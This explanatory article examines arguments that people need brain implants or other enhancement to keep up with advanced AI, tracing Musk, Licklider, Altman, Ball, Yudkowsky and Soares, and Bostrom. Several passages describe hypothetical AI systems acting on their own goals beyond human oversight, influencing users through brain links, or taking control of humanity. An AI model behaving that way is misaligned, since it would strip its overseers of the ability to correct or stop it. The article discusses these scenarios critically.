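# Human-AI symbiosis and whether people without brain implants could keep up with advanced AI

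## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Human-AI symbiosis is a lasting partnership in which a person and an AI system do together what neither does alone. The idea goes back to 1960, when it meant a person working with a computer at a screen. Elon Musk, a founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, did the most to popularize a more drastic version, in which the AI connects directly to the brain. In February 2017 he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that people would have to merge with machines or become irrelevant. Fortune quoted him as saying the obstacle was "mostly about bandwidth", meaning the speed of the link between a brain and its owner's digital self, "particularly output".

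TechSpot reported that he put typing on a phone at about 10 bits per second and communication between computers at around a trillion. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. At those rates, a person would need more than 3,000 years to type what a computer can send in a second.

Musk was still making the argument in September 2026. *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from 每经网, summarises an interview in which he said that even an AI that wished people well would find them too slow to talk to; for the AI it would be like a person talking to a tree. Others make the argument too. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) treats implants, and brain tissue grown from stem cells, as "a useful countermeasure against AI". In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller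 (2025) call Musk's reasoning "the standard one": progress in AI threatens to make people obsolete unless they augment themselves by merging with it. They add that it is much less clear how the merging would work.

Musk has made his case in pieces, over nearly a decade of talks and interviews. Assembled, it has six premises:

1. AI will far exceed human ability.
2. People communicate with machines slowly, above all in output, meaning what they send and not what they take in.
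3. This slowness is what keeps people from sharing in AI's abilities.
4. A link to the brain can widen the channel by enough, and in time.
5. A closely linked AI will act as part of the person.
6. So linked people keep their place, and unaugmented people, whose brains no implant, gene or other means has enhanced, lose theirs.

Premise 6 is the conclusion and depends on the other five. Musk's support for them is uneven. He supports premise 1 with forecasts. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says digital intelligence will pass biological intelligence "by a substantial margin", and in July 2026 he told The Economist that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humanity within about five years, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report. On premise 4, he told Axios that an implant for symbiosis was "probably on the order of a decade" away. He later attached a condition.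 Fortune (2024) reported that Neuralink would start with damaged neurons and might turn to healthy people once thousands of patients had used the implants for years and the risks had proved low.

For premise 5 he has an analogy. Phones and computers already form a "digital tertiary layer", he said in Dubai, on top of the primal brain and the cortex, as SiliconANGLE (2017) reported. For premise 6 he has another, the apes and monkeys that human beings pushed into small corners of the world. Premise 3 he mostly takes for granted, and it is probably the easiest to doubt. Someone can agree that AI will be far abler than people, and that typing is slow, and still think that typing isn't what holds people back. (A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster by telephone gains nothing from a faster line.)

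### Bits, bandwidth and brain-computer interfaces

The bit rate is the number of bits of information conveyed per second. A choice among N equally likely items conveys log₂ N bits. For example, if a person picks one of eight equally likely items on a screen, three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the choice, because each question can halve the remaining options. The choice therefore conveys three bits, and someone who makes one such choice every two seconds has a bit rate of 1.5 bits per second.

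Predictable choices convey less information. If one of the eight items comes up half the time and the other seven share the rest equally, the average choice conveys about 2.4 bits (the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all eight items, where p is each item's probability). A count of keystrokes therefore overstates what a typist conveys, since a u after a q, for example, adds almost no information. What counts as information also depends on the task. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that hitting a different key counts because it changes the text, while hitting the same key harder does not.

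Bandwidth is the highest bit rate a channel can carry, and in this debate the channel is usually the one between a person and a computer. Engineers who build implants, however, use the word for the capacity of the device, meaning how many electrodes it has, how much of the brain they cover, and how finely they record. Jiang distinguishes this capacity from the number of distinct brain states a system can identify in the recording, and from the rate at which a person can settle on something, recognise it as what they meant, and send it. An implant can collect a lot of neural data but yield little that is relevant to the task. Jiang calls the assumption that meaningful expression grows in step with device capacity the "BCI I/O myth". The six premises need some version of that assumption, because more electrodes help with premise 3 only if they let people express more.

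A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects the brain to a computer and reads brain activity, alters it, or both. The brain normally acts on the world through muscles and hormones. *Brain computer interfaces definitions and principles* (2020) defines a BCI as a device that measures brain activity and translates it into new, artificial outputs. This definition covers reading, which takes signals out of the brain. Writing puts signals in by stimulating the brain. Erler and Müller described devices that both read and write as still in research and development.

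Some BCIs work from outside the skull, such as those that pick up electrical activity through the scalp. Others, including Neuralink's, need surgery, which gives a sharper recording but carries more risk. On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive Neuralink's device. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes how a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, so that he could move a cursor by thinking about where he wanted it to go. This is reading, in which information passes from person to machine, and it fits Musk's emphasis on output.

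### Communication rate, speed gap, capability gap

The communication rate is the number of bits per second that pass between a person and a machine. The speed gap is the difference between how fast people and AI systems think and act. The capability gap is the difference between the problems each can solve, however long they take. A person with a perfect link to a machine could still think slowly, and an AI that ran at a human pace could still solve problems that no human expert can.

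*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, lists input and output speed separately from internal processing speed among the advantages that computers have over brains. Its yardstick for superintelligence starts with capability. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The report adds a speed requirement, that the system should take perhaps a tenth of the time.

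Two of the report's examples of what AI can already do illustrate the difference between a speed gap and a capability gap. In the first, AI converted Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Human programmers could do that too, given longer, so it is an example of the speed gap. In the second, AI proved that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" when an outside force acts on the fluid. This means that some quantity in the solution grows without limit in a finite time. The proof looks more like an example of a capability gap, though nobody knows whether people would eventually have found it.

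Reports of the Dubai talk blur a claim about how fast people communicate with one about how fast they think. TechSpot gave 10 bits per second as the speed at which people type on a phone, but ITPro's *Elon Musk* gave it as the limit on how fast they can "process information", which is a claim about thinking. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines* described the talk as being about the speed at which brains "operate and communicate", which combines the two claims.

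Musk also conflates them. In Shanghai, in remarks that Business Insider quoted, he said that to a computer "a millisecond is an eternity", and almost immediately put human bandwidth at a few hundred bits per second, or a few kilobits "if you're going to be generous". His figure for humans was 10 bits per second in 2017, hundreds or thousands in Shanghai, "a few" in 2024, and a peak of about 100 in 2026. These differences matter little next to a trillion, but they matter a good deal when estimating how much an implant could add.

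A wider channel directly affects only the communication rate. It closes the other two gaps only if premise 5 is true, in which case the AI's fast thinking and its solutions count as the person's own.

### What "keeping up" could mean

People who worry about keeping up with AI may be worried about understanding what it does and why, earning a living alongside it, or controlling it. Control here means oversight, which includes setting an AI system's goals, checking its work, and being able to correct or stop it. Musk was concerned with both work and control in 2017, when he said that a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The usefulness problem was about work. ITPro reported that he expected self-driving cars to displace drivers very quickly and said that somebody would have to find new roles for them. By September 2026 he was also saying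 that anything that speeds up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its users or society intend.

A person can have one of these without another. A patient can dismiss a surgeon whose work they can't follow, so they have control without much understanding. A programmer may understand what an AI has written and still find that nobody will pay a human to write it.

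The same distinction comes up when Genewein and colleagues consider a "human obsolescence" test for superintelligence. A system would pass if it did about as well alone as it did with a large group of people. People would then add nothing to the system's thinking, and it is hard to see who would hire them to think. But they call it an oversight to conclude that people would be obsolete, since people would still be needed to use the system for things that people find worthwhile.

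Musk has lately sounded close to giving up on human control of AI. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast from October 2026, reports him arguing that people will have lost control of AI once it is a million times more intelligent than they are. It would treat them as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. He hoped that training AI to seek the truth and be curious about the universe would lead it to find humanity worth having around. The account is a translation, so the exact wording may have shifted. If it has the substance right, it is hard to say what place linked people have under premise 6, unless premise 5 makes them part of whatever is in charge.

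### Symbiosis before implants

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider brought the word "symbiosis" from biology into computing in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the insect, whose larva lives inside the fig and depends on it for food.

His evidence that scientists needed such a partner was a log of his own time. He had found no time-and-motion study of technical work, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to write down what he did in the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on tasks that put him in a position to think, such as looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs and showing an assistant how to plot. When he compared six experiments on how well people make out speech against noise, he spent several hours getting the data into comparable form,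 because no two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose which problems to try largely by how convenient the clerical work would be.

Licklider studied only himself, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate. Still, the bottleneck he found was the tedious work surrounding his thinking, and it had little to do with how fast he could express his thoughts.

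His proposed division of labour follows from the log. People would set goals, ask questions, form hypotheses, judge results and handle very unlikely cases that no program had provided for. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the rest of the routine work between decisions.

He knew that people were slow, and called them "noisy, narrow-band devices". But he treated the mismatch in speed as a matter of cost, because a large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait on one person. He thought many people should share it. He wanted person and machine to communicate through a surface on which both could write and draw, and eventually through speech, with the machine recognising about 2,000 words. He also wanted people to be able to give a computer a goal, as they would a colleague, without spelling out each step. A goal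 usually takes fewer words than a procedure, so this would also let people convey more through a narrow channel.

Licklider expected the symbiosis to be temporary, and was ready to concede that machines alone would do most of the thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not be able to do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. By his count, that left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He more or less accepted premise 1 and proposed symbiosis for the period before it came true, whereas Musk proposes it as a way for people to keep their place afterwards.

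The two also differ over what the partnership is. Licklider was asking for roughly what chat windows now provide, a separate computer that its user deals with much as with "another engineer". Merging means a link so close that the AI works as part of the person. Vance describes what Silicon Valley calls "the Merge" as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, and contrasts it with the chat windows and agents through which everyone else uses AI.

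Licklider borrowed the phrase "mechanically extended man" for something much closer to Musk's version: systems in which the person supplies all the initiative and direction while the machine extends an arm or an eye. He did not count such a system as a symbiosis because it contains only one kind of organism. A digital layer that acts as part of its owner, as in premise 5, would be an extension of this sort. He used "humanly extended machines" for something like the outcome Musk fears, in which the people who remain mainly do the jobs that nobody managed to automate and are there "more to help than to be helped".

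## The case for linking brains to AI

Musk thought people's safety depended on merging with AI. He gave his fullest account of the argument to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* on Wait But Why in 2017.

Musk argued that people send information to computers too slowly. Someone using a phone is moving two thumbs, which he called "crazy slow". If so little gets from the person to the AI, he reasoned, the two will stay weakly integrated, and the AI will "go by itself" because the person is too slow to talk to. It would then be a separate system with its own goals. Musk didn't see how anyone could ensure that the goals of many such systems, all vastly more intelligent than people, would never conflict with human interests. He thought an AI was more likely to turn against people the more separate it was from them, and that a fast link would remove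 the separation.

Suppose an AI manages someone's savings and could usefully make a thousand decisions a minute, but its owner can approve only one. Either the AI waits, and the owner loses most of the benefit, or it makes the other 999 decisions alone. Musk plausibly expects it to end up making them alone. It is less clear why the AI would then turn on its owner, since acting alone gives it the opportunity to work against people but not a reason to. Musk's answer is that nobody knows how to guarantee the goals of a separate system, so he would rather not have one.

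Musk wanted an AI that works as a third layer of the mind. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he said. In his simplified anatomy, the limbic system produces hunger, fear and desire, and the cortex thinks and plans. People identify with both. Urban points out that a hungry person says "I'm hungry" and doesn't attribute the hunger to a part of the brain. If a linked AI had the same relationship to the cortex that the cortex has to the limbic system, its owner would say "I got it" when the AI solved a problem. A disagreement with the AI would feel like the familiar struggle over whether to get down to work.

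Urban was sympathetic to Musk but had trouble holding on to this idea. It made sense to him one night as he reread Musk's words, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he left them both confused. He ended up between believing it and taking Musk's word for it. Even if he had found the idea obvious, an AI could feel like part of its owner and still have different aims.

Urban and the technologist Ramez Naam also described four levels at which a link might connect a person to knowledge in the cloud. At the lowest level, a person asks for a fact and text appears in the mind's eye. At the second, the person simply knows the fact a second after asking. At the third, the knowledge comes at once, and the person can't tell whether it came from the cloud or from memory. At the highest, the person understands a subject as if they had studied it, so someone who downloaded *Moby-Dick*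 would also have opinions about its themes. Naam thought this last level would take a very long time, if it ever came. Musk's "it's you" probably requires something close to it, because a person who receives an AI's conclusions instantly but doesn't understand the reasons for them is still being advised.

Musk told Urban that people who didn't merge with AI would be left behind, "effectively useless or like a pet", for instance a house cat, and added, "A house cat's a good outcome, by the way." In that outcome, AI is benign, and people would be safe and well fed but would decide nothing important. This part of the argument for merging therefore doesn't depend on AI turning against people. But unlike cats, people without implants can tell an AI what they think of its plans, and a benign AI could act on what they say, even if they communicate slowly.

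The argument also depends on implants arriving in time. Musk didn't want superintelligence to get too far ahead of interfaces that merge brains with AI, and he had passed over genetics as an alternative because a child takes twenty years to grow up. In 2017 he estimated that people without disabilities could use an implant in about eight to ten years, or by about 2027 at the latest, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients.

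### Spreading the power

Musk worried that people could lose control if an AI went rogue or a small group monopolised AI. His first remedy for monopoly was OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory he founded with Sam Altman and others. It was meant to publish its research so that many people would reach powerful AI at about the same time. "If everyone's from planet Krypton, that's great," he told Urban, but a lone Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem.

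Brain implants extend the same idea. Anyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, and "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would decide the future together. Musk told Axios the aim was a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it in purely digital form. In support of this, Urban argued that people who could think with AI could also defend themselves with it, and that anyone who tried to do large-scale harm would face others with the same powers. He added that if AI were spread over so many owners, its goals would vary, so people would be less likely to lose control of all of it at once.

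How well this works depends on whether defence keeps up with attack. The checks hold if linked people can spot fraud as easily as others can devise it. But if one person can design a disease in a week and everyone else needs a year to develop a vaccine, giving billions of people the same ability makes matters worse. Urban admitted that the prospect of much more powerful people was scary, but he thought the balance would favour safety.

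Wide ownership of implants would spread power only if the owners also controlled the AI they connected to. In Urban's account, the implant is an interface to a customised AI system in the cloud, so somebody else runs the servers and sends out the updates. A billion people with a billion different purposes might all depend on a few companies' models and share the same faults. Urban himself warned that a hacker who could write to brains might change someone's vote or identity without their knowing. When he asked about privacy, Musk assured him that nobody could read a thought unless its owner willed it, but that assurance didn't cover writing to the brain.

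Much of the benefit Musk describes comes from wide access to AI, which phones already provide. An implant adds to that benefit only if phone users are weak because their link to AI is too slow. Musk's case also requires that linked people be hard to beat, even for a government or company that runs its AI without people in it.

### "Directionally correct"

Urban raised the most obvious difficulty with Musk, which is that a whole-brain interface would speed up communication but a person would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed and said more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem. But he argued that an improvement of several orders of magnitude would make things better and was "directionally correct", and he asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

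For communication this is a reasonable reply. A paralysed person who can type twice as fast is better off, even if they still type slowly. It's less clear that a partial solution brings a partial benefit for safety. With a better link, the owner of the savings in the earlier example might approve ten decisions a minute, but the AI would still make 990 alone, and the owner would have less time to think about each of the ten. Even a millionfold increase on the 100 bits per second that Musk now gives as the human peak would leave people ten thousand times slower than a computer that communicates at a trillion bits per second.

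A half-finished link could be a step backwards. If it writes to the brain as well as reading from it, an AI with bad aims could influence the user long before the user has much influence over the AI. Linking brains to AI is therefore the right direction only if the AI is trustworthy, or if the person mostly controls the machine rather than the reverse. Slowing AI down and improving oversight are also possible answers to Musk's question about other directions.

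### The 2024 version

In August 2024 Musk gave the podcaster Lex Fridman a version of this argument in which the AI is friendly from the start. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he began by estimating that people communicate at less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and that nobody communicates in a day that many tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models work with). The estimate is roughly right, though it runs somewhat low because a token usually conveys several bits. At four bits per token, a person would reach the one-bit average by talking steadily for about two hours.

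It is an odd figure for his argument, though. Someone who averages one bit per second on a channel that can carry ten or a hundred leaves most of its capacity unused, so a wider channel wouldn't by itself give them more to say.

Musk also conceded that with a faster link, it was "highly probable" that communication would become far more verbose. When people speak, they have to compress an idea into a few syllables, and he allowed that this might be good for them because they have to work out what matters. He compared the change to what happened with software. His first computer had 8 kilobytes of memory, so he thought about every byte, whereas a phone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes. If he is right, increasing the bit rate a thousandfold would increase what people manage to express by much less than that.

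Musk said that even in the most benign scenario, the AI would get bored waiting for people to produce a few words, which he compared to talking to a tree. When Fridman asked what use people would be to a superintelligence, Musk suggested that they might be a "source of will". The cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system, he said, yet it puts a great deal of effort into getting the limbic system food and sex. Phones and computers already help with this, for example through dating apps. A benign AI might serve people in the same way, with people supplying the purpose and the AI most of the intelligence.

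Musk also argued that slow human output makes it hard for an AI to know what people want. He compared the AI to someone who wants to make a plant happy when the plant isn't "saying a lot". If human output rose by three, six or more orders of magnitude, he thought it would be possible to "better align collective human will with AI". He said the idea may help with AI safety but is not a panacea.

In the 2017 version, the danger was that a separate AI might turn on people. In this version, the AI tries to please people but doesn't know how. That is easier to believe in one way, because even a devoted assistant makes mistakes when given too little instruction. But it assumes that somebody has already built an AI that tries to please people, which is a large part of the goal of alignment research. It also assumes that the AI learns about people mainly from what they deliberately send it, yet a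 good botanist learns a lot about trees by observing them, and people leave much more evidence of their wishes than trees do.

If implants became the main way for AI to learn what people want, it would learn most about people who had implants, and so might not reflect humanity's collective will. Musk expected hundreds of millions of people to have implants within a couple of decades, which would still leave out most of humanity. He also wanted to go beyond normal human abilities before Neuralink had healthy customers, by giving its paralysed patients "superpowers" that would let them communicate faster than anyone else.

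### What Musk has said since

At a Neuralink presentation in June 2025, Musk promised a larger improvement, saying the new hardware would do for the brain what broadband did for the 56-kilobit modem, according to Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025). The company planned to go from thousands of implants to, eventually, millions. In another appearance that year, transcribed by the quotation archive PolitiQuote, he said that things like Neuralink could "dramatically increase our intelligence". This is a bigger claim than increased bandwidth, since a faster link doesn't by itself make anyone more intelligent. In the same appearance he put the chance of an "awesome" future at 80 or 90 per cent, and compared the remaining possibility to *Terminator*.

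In January 2026 Elon Musk still presented implants as a safeguard. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reported that he planned to increase production that year so that people could keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry. By then, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build such systems, wanted to put off having children until Neuralink or something similar could augment their intelligence.

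In September, Musk named "biological enhancement" as a field he favoured for the next ten years, 每经网 reported, and his argument was almost unchanged from 2024, including the tree comparison. The bottleneck he describes has hardly changed since 2017, but he now seems to expect less safety from removing it. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded from an interview that Musk no longer seemed so concerned about whether humans survive, provided that the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is a hostile paraphrase that Musk might well reject, but it fits his October 2026 remarks about people losing control of AI, in which he placed his hopes in the AI's own curiosity and regard for truth. In 2017, he had wanted a link so that people would never have to depend on those qualities.

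### Altman and conflict between species

Sam Altman also argued for merging in 2017, and bandwidth had almost nothing to do with it. In his essay *The Merge* (2017), he reasoned that when two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they will come into conflict. What both would want, he thought, is to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". A merge was therefore probably the best case, because it would put people and AI on one team whose members all cared about one another. Otherwise people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do.)

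Altman thought the merge could take different forms, from putting electrodes in people's brains to a future where we "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Musk would not count the chatbot friendship as merging, because the chatbot is still a separate system, but it fits Altman's argument, since friends have less reason to fight over who is in charge. In that argument, care between the members of the team prevents the conflict, and electrodes don't make people and AI care about each other. An AI that cared about people and had no wish to dominate them would also remove the conflict, without any link, so Altman's case for merging looks a lot like a case for alignment.

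Altman's argument also depends on treating AI as a species. Living species compete because evolution favoured those that held on to food and territory. He doesn't explain why an AI would want dominance, and if it wouldn't, there is no conflict to resolve.

His evidence that the merge had already begun is also a problem for his argument. He wrote that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. As the algorithms improve, people adapt to them and then improve them further. He found it very hard not to do what the algorithms steered him toward, and became "extremely addicted" to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. He was angry and unhappy more often, and turned those feelings into productive change less often. If this is an early merge, close ties between people and AI evidently don't ensure that each benefits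 the other, because the systems pursue goals set by their makers, often at the users' expense.

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a company that develops BCIs. On 15 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* that it was joining the company's seed round, an early round of fundraising, but did not give an amount. The other co-founders it named are the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig. It said Altman was taking part "in a personal capacity".

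Merge Labs' stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". It hopes to safely reach much higher bandwidth by combining biology, devices and AI. OpenAI justified its investment by arguing that technology becomes more powerful and useful whenever people can express their intentions more directly. This reasoning is closer to Musk's point about output, used as a reason to build a product, and does not involve conflict between species.

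OpenAI, which will work with Merge Labs on scientific models, also expects AI to interpret users' intentions from "limited and noisy signals". This could make a BCI much easier to use, but faster output would not necessarily mean a wider channel between brain and computer. When an AI completes a faint signal by predicting what the user meant, some of the speed comes from the prediction rather than from the person conveying more information. The user then has to notice when the AI has guessed wrong.

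The investment is also relevant to the hope of spreading power. Musk helped to found Neuralink and founded the AI company xAI. Altman helped to found both OpenAI and Merge Labs. If the same few people supply both the implants and the AI they connect to, a customer who wants an implant as protection from monopoly has to buy it from them.

### Ball and the flood of complexity

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, reached a similar conclusion in early 2024 and thought surgery might not be necessary for anyone. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, he imagined that everyone would soon have an AI assistant with expertise in every technical field, and later the equivalent of a company of ten AI workers, then a hundred, then a thousand. He thought there would be limits to each worker's intelligence, but far fewer limits on the number of workers. Every person would be like the chief executive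 of a vast organisation that works around the clock. These organisations would deal with one another in ways their owners might not understand in detail.

In Ball's scenario, AI does what people ask, and they lose track of the world it creates. He wrote that augmenting the brain is "likely the only way" to keep up with all the new information, invention and complexity. He focused on wearable devices, which avoid many of the medical and regulatory problems of implants. One example is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Some employers already use it to monitor fatigue in heavy machinery operators. EEG signals are crude, but AI is good at interpreting this kind of data.

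Ball also had a reason for linking that Musk's argument lacks. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning they use it but can't write it down. An AI with access to brain data might draw on that knowledge, and might even state what its user wants better than the user could. Ball's example is an essay that someone has in mind but hasn't written. The system would detect connections between its themes and the person's other thoughts, including some they weren't aware of, turn them into a prompt, and produce the essay in seconds. A person linked in this way would contribute something the AI lacks, rather than linking merely to avoid being left out. It is unclear whether a wearable device could pick up anything so subtle. By Ball's own account, EEG is coarse and struggles to record activity deep in the brain.

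Ball was less committed to the hardware than his talk of fusion suggests. He observed that writing had profoundly changed the human mind by letting people look at their own thoughts, without requiring them to wear a device. He suggested that people might need only a breakthrough in user interface design. He had no idea whether any of these technologies would let people keep pace with AI, but he thought they might well lose their primacy if they didn't try.

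Ball worried most about people who refuse to merge. He considered merging a personal decision and wanted people to be free to opt out for medical, religious, family or other reasons. But those who merged would probably outcompete those who didn't, "perhaps comically so", and he doubted that markets would protect the rest, so government would probably have to. This is a darker picture than Musk's, in which billions of linked people keep one another in check. Ball also noted that powers seem less extraordinary once everybody has them. The advantage from merging would therefore shrink as more people did it, while life got harder for anyone who held out, and people could end up merging mainly to keep up with each other.

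### Which premises each argument needs

Musk's argument of 2017 needs all six premises. The later ones need fewer, or weaker versions of them:

| Premise | Musk, 2017 | Musk, 2024 | Altman, 2017 | Ball, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will far exceed human ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly in the amount of work it can do |
| 2. People communicate slowly, above all in output | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
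| 3. This slowness keeps people from sharing in AI's abilities | Yes | It mainly keeps AI from learning what they want | No | In part; complexity matters more |
| 4. A link to the brain can widen the channel by enough, and in time | Yes | Yes, though any large gain helps | No; friendship with a chatbot might do | No; a wearable or a better interface might do |
| 5. A linked AI will act as part of the person | Yes | No, if it already means well | No; it has to care about people | No; it has to work for them |
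| 6. Linked people keep their place and unaugmented people lose theirs | Yes | Less clearly | For humanity as a whole, if a chatbot friend counts as a link | Yes, unless government steps in |

Evidence that implants will improve too slowly would seriously weaken Musk's case but barely affect Altman's. Evidence that a linked AI wouldn't share its owner's aims would undermine Musk's 2017 argument, but he could defend his 2024 argument by replying that the AI was friendly anyway.

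All of them also rely on a seventh premise, that nobody will hold AI back for long. Musk told Urban in 2015 that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI at all. By 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect and that he should help develop it well. He told Axios that slow, linear regulation was up against an exponential threat. Altman wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped". Ball gave the most detailed reasons. He argued that because anyone can copy software at no cost, a government that wanted hard limits would have to be ready to use force anywhere in the world. The alternatives he saw were to put every AI data centre under a global institution or to destroy them all, and he thought all three options would take unprecedented surveillance and coercion. If he is wrong, people have more time, and could use it to make themselves smarter by slower means than a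 link to AI.

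## The case for making people smarter by other means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agree with Musk that AI will leave people behind, and they also want people to become smarter. But they don't expect a brain link or any other enhancement to let people keep up. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everybody. They therefore want the world to stop developing it and use the time to improve human thinking. This plan fails if Musk, Altman and Ball are right to assume that nobody will hold AI back for long.

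In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses. Nobody using the technology of 1908 could have built a half-mechanical horse to compete with Ford's Model T. Such a horse is possible in principle, and some version might even match the fastest racecar. But engineers would still have built the racecar first, even if they had started on the horse two to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

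They expect the same order for minds because enhancement is in its infancy and far more constrained than AI as a way to produce greater intelligence. Car designers can choose every part, while anyone improving a horse has to keep the animal alive. AI developers can likewise change a system, test it and copy what works, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Yudkowsky and Soares add that loading knowledge straight into a brain would require scientists to decode the "data format" of thought and belief. A partial understanding of that format might help AI researchers before biologists finished decoding it, so work on brain links could speed up AI.

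They also doubt that a good link would be enough. Someone who could download experiences and control ten computers by thought would face an AI that did the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. Musk could answer that the AI would be part of the linked person, who would then have its million computers too (premise 5). The comparison with horses also assumes that people would compete with the AI, but they could direct it without matching its speed, as a driver does with a car.

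### What the enhanced people would do

Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter people mainly to solve the alignment problem. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they call the problem solvable but far beyond today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. They give the example of alchemists, who repeatedly fooled themselves into thinking they knew how to turn lead into gold, even though knowing how should be a noticeably different state of mind from merely feeling enlightened. People can usually recover from such mistakes and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a second chance with superintelligence.

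They hope that researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. This is a lot to expect from intelligence alone, given that Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before turning to human enhancement, says in *FAQ* (2026) that wisdom and sanity are probably even harder to amplify than intelligence. He wants enhancement to reach many people so that some of them will also happen to have those qualities.

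Many AI researchers hope that AI itself will do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve the problem would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. They argue that people come "pre-aligned" because an enhanced person would have much the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They still take seriously the possibility that enhanced people would try to seize power, so they would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in an institution with good incentives.

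The strength of this argument depends on how far the enhancement goes. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen's survey of the field, objected that nobody knows how to preserve a human or artificial mind's preferences while greatly increasing its intelligence. This worry is minor for someone slightly cleverer than von Neumann, but becomes serious if enhancement takes a person far outside the range of people who have ever lived.

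Enhanced people could be useful even if they failed to solve alignment. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such people might design better treaties and institutions. They might also speed up medicine and science so much that there would be less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

To keep pace with AI, most people would need to be enhanced repeatedly for as long as AI kept improving. Solving alignment would require a large group of researchers to reach a certain level of intelligence and then have years or decades to work. That is a smaller task, but it has a stricter deadline because a solution would be useless once somebody had built an unaligned superintelligence.

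The philosopher Nick Bostrom also separated the two aims in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014). He thought that enhancing people first was perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence, though it would not enable them "to keep up with the machines". He expected machines to overtake people sooner as a result, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favoured enhancement because he wanted more competent people in charge of the transition. Unless AI development is halted, though, enhancement could provide less extra time than intended.

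### The routes compared

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom judged that AI and brain emulation could lead to full superintelligence, biological enhancement perhaps to a weak form of it, and BCIs probably to neither, according to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. He still thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived, according to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. He expected biological enhancement and emulation to succeed through enough incremental progress and found the path to AI less clear, but AI has since advanced much faster than the other two.

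**Embryo selection** is the route closest to current practice. Parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) have several embryos tested, and a genetic score predicts which is likely to have the highest IQ. A simple formula gives the average gain over picking an embryo at random:

gain in IQ points ≈ 15 × *i* × √(*v*/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. *v* is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic score explains. It is halved because genetic variance among siblings is only about half that among unrelated people. *i* is how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the average one, about 1.54 for ten embryos.

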